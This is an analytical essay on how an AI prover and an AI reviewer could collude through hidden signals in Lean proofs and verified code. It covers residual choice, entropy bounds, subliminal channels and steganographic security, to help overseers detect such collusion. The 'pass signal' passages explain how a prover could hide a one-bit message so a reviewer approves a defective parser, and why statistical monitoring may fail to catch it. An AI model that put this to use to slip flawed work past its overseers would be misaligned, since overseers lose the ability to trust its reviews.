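# Collusion between AI provers and AI reviewers through signals in verified proofs and code

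## What a proof checker settles and what it leaves to reviewers

AI provers and AI reviewers could collude in systems where AI models check one another's work. In such a system, one model writes a mathematical proof, or a program and a proof that the program is correct. A small conventional program checks the proof, and other AI models then judge the result or build on it. The checker rejects invalid proofs, whoever wrote them, but it does not control which correct proof or program the first model submits. The model could use that freedom to pass a message to the others.

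### A parser and its proof

Suppose a company needs a file parser, a program that turns the bytes of a file into a structured record for other software. Attackers often target parsers because they handle files from strangers, so the company wants a proof as well as tests. Its engineers write a specification, a formal statement that the parser must return the encoded record for every valid file and an error for every other sequence of bytes.

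The prover, an AI model that the company does not trust, writes the parser and a proof that the parser meets the specification. The artifact is everything in the files the prover delivers, including comments and the names of helper functions. The checker, a small trusted program, accepts or rejects the proof. A second AI model, the reviewer, then reads the artifact and advises whether to ship it. The overseers (the engineers and the tools they trust) rely on that advice. After the parser ships, other models call it, maintain it and copy from its source.

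This is close to existing practice. In his lecture slides *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote the compression library zlib and proved the new code correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any input under a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original.

That theorem is written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant created by de Moura's team. A proof assistant is software for writing formal proofs, in which every step reduces to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code.

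Most of Lean is there for convenience, to search for steps, fill in details and assemble a complete proof object, and none of that machinery has to be reliable. A much smaller program, the kernel, tests each step of the finished object against the rules and rejects the whole if one step fails. A proof can therefore come from an author nobody trusts, just as a filled-in sudoku grid is right or wrong regardless of who filled it in. Checking a proof also takes far less work than finding one. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took people about 20 work-years by Hales's count. When a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, an independently written kernel accepted the full export in under half an hour, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

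### How Lean's comparator works

A kernel alone is not quite enough against a hostile author, because a Lean file can change what notation means or run its own code while Lean builds it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. For those it recommends a tool called comparator. In *FRO's new verifier*, a forum discussion from before the tool's release, Rute and Böving (2025) describe its underlying idea as trusting one file completely and assuming that the other is "arbitrarily evil".

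For the parser, the procedure in the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, would run like this:

1. The engineers write a challenge file, which holds the specification with gaps where the prover's work should go. They also list the theorems to check and the axioms (assumptions that need no proof) that the solution may use. Normally these are Lean's three standard axioms.
2. Comparator builds the challenge file and exports the result to a plain data format.
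3. It builds the prover's solution inside a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the solution's code away from the rest of the machine, and exports that too.
4. It compares the two exports. Every definition on which the specification depends has to be the same in both, symbol for symbol.
5. It confirms that the proof uses no axiom outside the list.
6. It replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the engineers ask for it, through a second kernel called nanoda, which has a different author and a different programming language.

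The axiom list in step 5 guards against shortcuts around the kernel. For instance, Lean can run compiled code and trust the result, but each such use adds an axiom to the list. Faults in the code around the kernel can also make a bad proof look verified. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to display its marks of approval beside a nonsense proof, although the kernel had no bug, by exploiting a fault in the function that slices strings (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

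If all six steps succeed, the engineers know that the kernel accepted the solution as a proof of the statement in their challenge file, using only permitted axioms. This guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, and if nobody compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, since compiling it could have tampered with the challenge. The sandbox must also work, the user must not run the tool with administrator rights, and the helper programs must be in place. The kernel must be correct, or at least one of the two if both run. The Lean Language Reference adds that Lean's logic must be sound, comparator must connect its components correctly, and the challenge file must be free of human error.

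The procedure works even for enormous proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that the 17 million lines proved exactly that statement, and several kernels accepted the proof. The communities certified it within a day, and nobody had to read the proof to do so.

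### When the kernel is wrong

Kernels have bugs, and several came to light in 2026. In July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple arithmetic procedure, and the official kernel accepted it. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check on one part of certain type definitions, and that a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. The developers had a fix an hour after they received a minimal example. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that the exploit worked even in Comparator.

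How much a second kernel helps is disputed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote days after the Collatz affair that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, so they don't fully answer Paulson, but they suggest that the two programs rarely fail in the same place.

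Lean's defences have since improved. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists fixes for three more soundness problems, all found in adversarial testing with AI. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean would come with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to.

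All this work addresses a different risk from collusion. If it succeeded completely and no kernel ever erred again, the parser's prover could no longer get an invalid proof accepted, but it could still choose among valid ones. A valid proof that also carries a message would pass the official kernel, nanoda, con-leche and any future kernel, because accepting it would be correct.

### What acceptance leaves open

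Acceptance settles less for a program than for a theorem. The parser's challenge file has two gaps, one for the proof and one for the parser itself. Comparator's documentation calls the second kind a definition hole and warns that solvers can often game it. In one example, the solver must answer the Riemann hypothesis by giving a statement equivalent to it. The solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis again, prove in one line that it is equivalent to itself, and pass. In a second example, the solver must give a number above 37, and 38 or any larger number passes. The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, for every solution of this kind, including the parser.

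The reviewer's first job is to check whether the specification says what people meant. If the engineers had required only that the parser never return a wrong record, a parser that rejects every file would qualify. Such mistakes are easy to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and zero cubed plus zero cubed equals zero cubed. The post also looks at 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. In around 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

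The most systematic evidence comes from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), which audited five collections of Lean problems used to score AI provers, in 13 released variants with about 10,000 problems. Automatic tools raised 4,833 findings, most of them possible hazards such as division without a check for zero (in Lean, two divided by zero is zero). For 398 findings, the tools also produced a mechanical certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that nothing can satisfy its assumptions.

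These figures show that faulty statements survived in widely used material, which people often took to be reliable because the kernel checks every proof. They are not error rates, because the variants overlap, so one flaw can count several times, and half of the 398 are unsound axioms in a single collection, ProverBench. The flaws also come from mathematics problems, and a parser's specification may contain other kinds of mistakes.

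Some of the faults made problems impossible to solve. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements in 20 certified cases on which two AI provers had scored zero. One prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. The opposite fault, a statement weaker than intended, matters more for the parser because the checker will accept work that falls short. The paper describes how Aristotle, an AI system, settled a problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared.

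A specification can be correct but omit something important. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a Claude agent attack the verified compression library with malformed inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. However, it found an overflow in Lean's runtime, which supports every Lean program, and crashed the library's archive parser with a 156-byte file. The file's header listed a size of several exabytes, and the parser tried to reserve that much memory. No theorem covered the archive parser, but the company's specification would not have prevented the crash either, because it covers what the parser returns and not how much memory it requests. The specification also doesn't cover speed or whether anyone could maintain the code.

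A proof checker does not check comments or documentation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow with the accompanying written proof and found that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof still proves its own formal statement, but it doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, and many ordinary cases remain solvable, but it rules out a program that checks the meaning of prose the way a proof checker checks logic. Reviewers therefore still have to judge whether the prose matches the formal proof.

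### Why the judging goes to AI reviewers

Miranda (2026) recommends in *Asking the Right Question* that the verifier check the answer while a human checks the question. This worked for the Riemann hypothesis, where the question was a short definition in Mathlib that experts had vetted long before.

Other questions take much longer to state. Xena describes an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, spread through more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and the blog's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups carefully. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

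The artifacts are longer still. According to Hales, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines in 11 days. de Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. People can leave the proof of a pure theorem unread, and some designs discard it after the check. But the parser's code has to be kept because people want to run it, and someone has to decide whether it is any good.

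The reviewer is increasingly an AI model. Tau Ceti is a library of formal mathematics with over three million lines. According to the Lean website, humans set its direction, AI contributors both write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs. Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run the checks on the Riemann proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models as reviewers on 92 problems with known labels, asking them to find mismatches between each informal problem and its Lean version. GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. It was far less reliable on outright mistranslations, which take a real grasp of the mathematics to find, than on missing conditions or mismatched definitions. The researchers recommend using models as a first screen and leaving the final decision to people. Newer models may well do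 better, but an honest reviewer as accurate as GPT-5.2 would still miss about one error in eleven, so overseers can learn very little about a reviewer's honesty from one bad approval.

### The risk

The collusion considered here begins with an artifact whose proof is valid. The prover can choose among all the artifacts that would pass the same check, and it could choose one for a feature that it expects another model to read and act on. Such a feature is a signal, and models collude when they use signals to cooperate against the interests of the overseers they should be serving. A pass signal is meant to get the reviewer to approve the artifact. It is useful only if the artifact has a defect that an honest reviewer would object to, as when a parser meets its specification but crashes on a small hostile file. A start signal is meant to get one or more models, such as those that maintain the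 parser months later, to begin an action together. It reaches the models that read the code even if the parser is excellent and the reviewer approves it for good reasons.

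## How many different artifacts can pass the same check

The parser's specification fixes only part of what the files contain, so the prover can choose among all the artifacts that would pass the same check. This freedom is called residual choice, and the prover could not send a message without it. If only one artifact could pass, the prover would have to submit that one regardless of its message, and the reviewer would learn nothing from seeing it.

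### Surface, structure and substance

The prover makes choices in three layers of the artifact. The surface layer consists of names, comments, layout and the order of declarations that don't depend on one another. Changing any of these doesn't affect the logic of the program or the proof.

Structure is how the prover divides up the work. The prover chooses which facts to state as separate lemmas (small theorems used in a larger proof), which steps to take, and which to leave to Lean's automation.

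Substance covers the algorithm, the main argument of the proof and any behaviour that the specification does not mention. Two parsers can return the same record for every file even if one reads the file piece by piece and the other loads it all into memory first. The specification requires "an error" for every invalid file, so the prover also chooses the error messages unless the engineers specified their wording.

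A defect and a signal can be in different layers. If the parser crashes on a small hostile file, the defect is in the substance, but the prover could use a surface feature to ask the reviewer to overlook it.

Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, compared 19 Lean proofs of three theorems. Seven prove that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's argument is to multiply the primes on any finite list, add one, and take a prime factor of the result, which cannot be on the list. Nikolaou wrote this argument in one piece, as a lemma with a corollary, and in finer steps, so these three versions differ in structure. Goldbach's proof builds different numbers and Furstenberg's uses topology, so they differ from Euclid's in substance. The seven proofs range from 50 to 869 tokens (words and symbols) of source text.

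The layers are not perfectly separate. In a smaller proof system, Nikolaou ran some of these proofs as programs to see which missing prime each produced. Furstenberg's proof gave the same prime as Euclid's on all 1,024 test lists. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, both gave 211, while Goldbach's gave 17. A reader would call Furstenberg's argument very different from Euclid's, but someone who saw only the outputs could not tell them apart. Similarly, a reviewer who reads the parser's source can see all three layers, but a model that only calls the finished program can see only how it behaves.

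### Proof irrelevance

Most of this variety makes no difference in Lean's logic. According to Lean's reference manual, any two proofs of the same proposition are completely interchangeable, a principle called proof irrelevance. Later work relies only on the proposition being true, however it was proved.

*Equal* has several meanings in Lean, and *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) distinguishes three:

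- Syntactic equality requires the same expression, apart from details such as extra spaces. The expressions x + 0 and x are not syntactically equal.
- Definitional equality requires that Lean's built-in rules can convert one expression into the other. Proof irrelevance is one of those rules.
- Propositional equality requires only a proof that the two are equal. As real numbers, 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 are equal in this sense but not definitionally.

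Two proofs of one theorem are therefore always definitionally equal, however little text they share. Nikolaou used Lean's kernel to compare 70 pairs of proofs. The two proofs in each pair proved the same theorem, and the kernel treated them as equal in every case.

Stricter comparisons have the opposite problem of treating versions of the same argument as different proofs. Logicians have long proposed that two proofs are the same if they simplify to the same normal form, a version with the detours removed. In Nikolaou's Lean experiments, differently written versions of one argument never reached the same normal form. This makes it hard to reduce proofs to a canonical form, one fixed representative for all equivalent artifacts. The list of permitted axioms doesn't narrow the choice of proof much either, since all 19 proofs used the same three axioms.

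Proof irrelevance restricts where a message can travel. A Lean program generally cannot compute ordinary data from the details of a proof, and Lean erases proofs when it compiles a program. A signal hidden in the parser's proof would therefore never reach the running parser, but it would remain in the source files, which the reviewer reads.

Lean does not treat all correct parsers as equal in this way. *Foundations* (2020) explains that when a value is paired with a proof that it has some property, two such pairs are equal if their values are equal. The parser and its proof of correctness form such a pair, so replacing the proof gives an equal pair, but replacing the parser may not. However, Lean treats the parser as a mathematical function, so two parsers with the same output for every input are provably equal even if one needs a thousand times as much memory.

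### Counting the bits

If M different artifacts would pass the check, the prover can use its choice among them to send the reviewer one of at most M messages, because each artifact can have only one meaning. A b-bit message is one of 2^b possibilities, so a single choice carries at most log₂ M bits. Two artifacts allow one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and 1,024 allow ten.

Independent choices multiply the number of possible artifacts, so their bits add up. If the prover makes k independent two-way choices, it can produce 2^k artifacts, enough to encode k bits. Ten lemmas that don't depend on one another can appear in 3,628,800 orders, enough for almost 22 bits. If some of the lemmas use others, fewer orders are possible, because a Lean declaration can use only what comes before it.

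A pass signal needs one bit, because it only has to separate "approve this artifact" from "judge it as usual". A start signal also needs one bit if the receiving models' action and its timing are already set, and more if the signal has to specify either. These figures assume that senders and receivers interpret each choice the same way, which they may have no way to arrange.

For proofs, M has no upper limit because, as Nikolaou points out, anyone can add detours to a proof and it will still be a proof. Limiting file length would make M finite, but still far too large to be much use as an estimate of what a careful prover could send.

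### Why honest variety matters more than M

A prover that wants to avoid notice can't use most of the M artifacts. A parser with 40 pointless lemmas would pass the checker, but engineers would wonder what the lemmas were for. If the artifact has to look like honest work, how much the prover can signal depends on how much honest artifacts vary and how often each kind occurs.

Information theory measures this variety as entropy. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that an honest prover would submit each of the M artifacts. Their entropy is

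H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_M log₂ p_M).

The entropy H equals log₂ M if all M artifacts are equally likely, and is smaller otherwise. Suppose 1,024 parsers would pass, but an honest prover submits the same one 99 percent of the time and divides the remaining 1 percent evenly among the others. The maximum, log₂ M, is ten bits per artifact, but H is about 0.18 bits. A prover that used all 1,024 parsers equally often would hardly ever submit the usual one, so anyone who knew what it normally submits would notice within a few submissions.

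Still, 0.18 bits is enough for an occasional pass signal. Entropy is an average over artifacts, and a yes-or-no signal that is "yes" once in a hundred artifacts averages about 0.08 bits per artifact. The prover could submit the usual parser for ordinary work and depart from it only when it had a defect to hide. If that happened about once in a hundred deliveries, it would depart from the usual parser as often as an honest prover does. Low variety rules out long or frequent messages much more firmly than it rules out a rare one-bit signal. Whether overseers would notice also depends on how well they know the honest frequencies, and even if they know those frequencies well, their ability to detect hidden messages is limited.

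Some evidence suggests that a single prover varies little in the proof strategies it tries. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs, on 244 problems. The model solved 38 problems with 16 attempts at each, 42 with 32 attempts, and still 42 with 64. When Burton supplied a fixed schedule of opening steps and hints, it solved 55, 58 and 60 problems with the same numbers of attempts. Burton suggests that the model uses a narrow set of strategies unless something prompts it to try others.

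That is indirect evidence, because Burton counted solved problems, not the different proofs the model could write for one problem. Newer and larger models may also write more varied proofs. Still, his results suggest that the variety among honest proofs can be tiny compared with M, and that it depends on the instructions as well as the model. To learn what is normal for the parser's prover, overseers would need samples produced under similar instructions.

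Variety between authors seems much larger. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) tested an AI prover on theorems from seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Of the 341 proofs the AI completed, 93.55 percent differed from the human-written originals, even though both sets of proofs were short, with about six methods and cited facts on average. The percentage counts a small change in wording the same as a new argument, so it is better evidence of many possible texts than of many possible ideas. Overseers would also learn little from comparing an AI's proof with a human's, since nearly every honest AI proof would fail to match.

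A better comparison is with other AI-written code. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four AI-generated libraries with Mathlib and two other human-written ones. The AI-generated libraries had 0.81 to 3.22 inline claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written libraries. Inline claims are facts proved inside a longer proof, where no other declaration can use them. The AI systems also marked 14 to 37 percent of their declarations private, which hides them from other files, while the human authors marked 1 to 4 percent. A parser with a fifth of its declarations private would therefore be unusual in Mathlib but within the range found in the AI-generated libraries.

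These habits depend on the purpose of the code as well as on who wrote it. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs has 0.89 inline claims per theorem, which is within the AI range, although only 3.3 percent of its declarations are private. A parser might therefore look unusual only because parsers differ from the mathematics that people have measured.

Matching such averages would barely limit a dishonest prover. If exactly 20 of 100 declarations have to be private, there are still about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose them, which is roughly 69 bits. Many of those selections would not compile, because other files need some of the declarations, and many more would look odd to a careful reader. But a prover that needs to send only one bit can do so even if nearly all the selections are ruled out.

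### Certificates with and without choice

The definition of residual choice is easiest to test on certificates, which are short pieces of data that make an answer easy to check. Suppose the checker asks for the prime factors of 60 in increasing order. The only correct list is 2, 2, 3, 5, and every whole number above 1 has exactly one such list. M is therefore 1, the residual choice is log₂ 1 = 0, and the prover has no choice it can use to send a signal.

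This depends on a strict format. If the checker accepted the factors in any order, 60 would have 12 correct lists, enough to carry about 3.6 bits. Optional spaces or comments would add more.

A 3-colouring gives each node of a graph one of three colours so that connected nodes never share a colour. Some graphs allow only one way to sort the nodes into three groups, but the prover can still choose which group is red, which is green and which is blue. There are six ways to do that, so the choice can carry log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits, which is more than enough for a pass signal. If the graph consists of ten unconnected parts, each with only one possible grouping, the prover can choose the colours for each part separately. That gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, valid colourings, which can carry nearly 26 bits.

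A long proof leaves the prover much more freedom. Nikolaou cites a catalogue of over 200 proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about which numbers are squares when only remainders count. The choice among 200 proofs can carry up to 7.6 bits, and the prover can add more through how it names lemmas and divides the proof into steps. With the parser, the prover has this freedom in the proof and more in the code, so the parser is much closer to the long proof than to the list of factors.

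### Two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis

The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 illustrate the scale. The original has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code. Two of those files contain the whole claim and cite theorems from the rest.

Five days later Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof made with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. Its theorem statements are identical to the original's. Rubinstein checked the original and the compact edition, and both passed. The same few statements therefore have two valid proofs, one nearly 230 times as long as the other.

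Unused code accounted for very little of that difference. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers first tried to shorten the original by deleting everything the final theorems didn't depend on. This would have removed about 8 percent at most, and their shortened version never compiled. The large reduction came only when Sernau's group rewrote the proof. The original proof used most of its lines, but another author could prove the same theorems without them.

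Jay writes that only one file in the original has any comments, while the readable edition has extensive documentation, so a longer proof doesn't necessarily offer more room for signals in every layer.

The size of the files does not show how much choice Claude had. Sutherland's export of the original proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes and compresses to 7.7, but compression does not separate the steps the mathematics required from those Claude could have replaced. If each file contained just one independent two-way choice, which is a deliberately modest assumption, the original would have room for 175,187 bits. That is about 22 kilobytes, or a few thousand words of English. The compact edition, with 794 files, would have room for 794 bits, or a sentence or two. Both amounts are far more than a pass signal needs.

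Nobody has reported a signal in either proof, but the published checks were not searches for one. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only that the original proof was correct. Rubinstein also scanned its source files for unproved assumptions.

A pass signal would have been of little use here anyway, because the certification, unlike the decision to ship the parser, did not depend on an AI reviewer's judgement.

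## Signals, recognisable style and shared blind spots

Suppose the parser crashes on a small hostile file and the reviewer approves the parser anyway. The prover may have signalled the reviewer to approve it, the reviewer may have favoured it because its style was familiar, or the reviewer may have missed the crash for the same reason the prover did. The overseers see the same bad approval in each case, but the right response depends on the cause. If the models colluded, the overseers should stop trusting both. If the reviewer made an honest mistake, they could keep it and add another reviewer with different weaknesses.

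A recognisable style is a trace, a feature that reveals something about its author although nobody chose it for that purpose. A shared blind spot is a flaw that the prover and the reviewer both miss because they are alike, and it involves no message.

### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, set out the standard model of hidden signals in 1983. In the version retold in *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009), two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. All their letters pass through a warden, who will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a code. An encrypted letter would give them away, because encryption hides only the content of a message. They have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary, so that the warden doesn't know a secret message exists. This is called steganography.

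Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, call the story a ruse to interest academics in verifying nuclear arms treaties, which was then a classified subject. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location.

Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, dates the problem to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviets count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Under the plan described in a ScienceBlogs (2018) post, trucks would keep moving 100 missiles among the silos, and a sealed unit at each silo would detect whether a missile was there. A Soviet-built cryptographic module would authenticate the answer. Simmons realised that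 the module could also hide the silo's location in the authentication data. The National Security Agency thought this was possible in theory but easy to prevent. Parts of the story are uncertain. One reader of the post doubted that the treaty limited Minuteman missiles at all, and the blogger could not reconstruct the original method from Simmons's account.

In the simplest example in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), every message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The country monitoring the exchange decrypts whichever form arrives, finds the text it expected, and correctly concludes that the text hides nothing. The intended receiver also notices which form arrived, and so learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

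The proof checker is in the same position as the monitoring country, since it would have accepted other parsers too. The prover has an advantage over Simmons's sender. In Simmons's first scheme, the hidden bits were taken from the bits that protected the message against forgery, so every hidden bit weakened that protection. A prover gives up nothing comparable when it picks one helper name over another.

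### How a signal gets its meaning

Neither of Simmons's two encrypted forms means anything by itself. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis explained how such a sign can come to mean something. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) set out his model in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. A sender and a receiver both have a stake in the result of the receiver's act. The sender sees the state of the world but can only produce signs, which it chooses by a rule that matches signs to states. The receiver can act but sees only the signs, so it follows a rule that matches acts to signs.

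Lewis's example was the lantern code of the American Revolution, one lantern if the British came by land and two if by sea. The code worked because the man in the church tower and Paul Revere used matching rules. The reverse code would have worked just as well. Once the rules match, neither side can do better by changing only its own rule, which makes the pair of rules a Nash equilibrium.

For a pass signal, the state is whether the parser has a defect that an honest reviewer would object to. The prover might include some feature only when there is such a defect, and the reviewer might approve any parser with the feature and judge the rest as usual. If every parser had the feature, it would carry no information about which ones were defective, and the reviewer could do no better than ignore it. A pass signal therefore has to vary with the presence of such defects, and overseers can look for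 that pattern.

A start signal, by contrast, is meant to coordinate the acts of several models, so it doesn't have to report a state of the world. Planer and Godfrey-Smith treat this kind of coordination as an extension of the same signalling model.

Lewis assumed rational agents who had common interests and knew a good deal about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection can produce signalling in organisms with little or no psychology. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that reinforcement learning and other processes that keep successful behaviour and drop unsuccessful behaviour can do the same. In all these cases, the sender's rule for when to produce a sign and the receiver's rule for how to respond to it shape each other.

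The three explanations differ in how the prover's choice and the reviewer's response are related. With a signal, each depends on the other. With a trace, the reviewer may respond to the prover's style, but the prover would have written the same way for any reader. With a shared blind spot, the reviewer misses the flaw and isn't responding to a signal or to the prover's style.

### When a hidden message is undetectable

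Overseers might hope to find signals by comparing artifacts with honest ones. The cryptographer Christian Cachin gave this comparison a precise form in 1998. Let C be the probability distribution of honest artifacts and S the distribution of artifacts from a prover that hides messages. Their relative entropy is

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ (C(x) / S(x)),

where the sum runs over all artifacts x that an honest prover might produce. It measures how well statistics can separate the two. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates Cachin's definition, a hiding method is ε-secure if the relative entropy is below ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

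Suppose honest provers use a certain phrase in 1 percent of parsers, and a dishonest prover uses it in 2 percent but otherwise writes like an honest one. The relative entropy is about 0.0045 bits per parser. If the prover is honest, a set of 1,000 independent parsers would typically be only about 23 times as likely to come from an honest prover as from the dishonest one, even if the overseers knew both percentages exactly. Ten parsers would provide almost no evidence. If the dishonest prover also used the phrase in exactly 1 percent of parsers, the relative entropy would be zero and no number of parsers would help the overseers tell the two apart.

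For perfect security, the prover must encode hidden messages in artifacts so that each artifact appears exactly as often as it would from an honest prover. Cachin thinks this is infeasible for human writing because nobody can simulate a person's language exactly. Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* reports that a group including Samuel Sokota and Christian Schroeder de Witt achieved it for text, images and sound from generative models, whose probabilities a program can read. Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in real media, says in the same article that an exact model of human-made digital media will never exist.

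An AI prover's output is closer to the favourable case because the prover samples its text from a distribution. But the group's algorithms read the model's probabilities from outside, and a prover that only writes text may not be able to estimate its own probabilities well enough to achieve the same result.

Hopper and colleagues ask for something weaker than perfect security, and closer to what matters in practice. They imagine a game in which a warden receives either honest output or output with a hidden message and has to say which. The warden knows the hiding method and the honest distribution, and may even choose the hidden message. The warden's advantage is

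|Pr(says "hidden" when there is a message) − Pr(says "hidden" when there is none)|.

The method is secure if no warden with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. Hopper and colleagues prove that secure methods exist under these assumptions:

- The sender and receiver share a key, secret information that the warden lacks.
- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography depends on them.
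- The sender can draw repeated, independent samples from the exact distribution of honest output, given everything sent so far.
- Honest output varies enough. At regular intervals, the sender must have a real choice of what to send next.
- Access to samples of honest output doesn't help anyone break the cryptography.
- The warden reads the messages but does not alter them. Hopper and colleagues have a second method that survives limited alterations, but no method survives a warden who can replace each message with a fresh honest one.

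The sampling assumption is the weakest. Hopper and colleagues warn that their proofs hold only if the sampling is perfect, and that a real warden would exploit any imperfection. Longer messages also require far more samples, since hiding b bits in one block of output takes about 2^b samples. Hiding 30 bits in a single block would take about a billion samples, but hiding one bit takes only about two, so a one-bit pass signal is the easiest case for the prover.

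Even if all the assumptions hold, collusion may still be detectable, because the result covers hiding the message but not the defect. If honest provers rarely write parsers that crash on small files, and one prover often does, its output no longer looks honest, whatever its helper names look like. The parser's overseers can also see the reviewer's verdicts and run the reviewer again on something else, whereas the warden in the game never sees what Bob does with the letters.

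The result also depends on the shared key. Two models that never had a chance to agree on a key would need another way to give a feature its meaning, and the proof doesn't provide one.

### Style as a trace

An AI reviewer could treat a parser leniently because it resembles the reviewer's own work. This is self-preference, a tendency to rate one's own output, or that of a closely related model, above equally good work by others. It can happen even when the reviewer doesn't recognise the author, because the reviewer may find familiar code easier to follow and mistake that ease for quality.

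To measure self-preference, overseers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the reviewer, because a model's own work may be better. They could plant the same defects in 100 parsers written by models related to the reviewer and in 100 written by unrelated models. If the reviewer approved 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, the gap of 20 would be a fair estimate of the effect of style. With naturally occurring defects, the gap would be harder to interpret, since related models may make the same mistakes they are bad at detecting.

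Asher and Pellegrino's comparison of libraries suggests that AI authorship can leave visible traces in Lean code, but a reviewer couldn't tell from that alone which model wrote the parser. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is better evidence for model-specific traces. In this effect, a model picks up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

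The effect is usually much stronger if the student and teacher share a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

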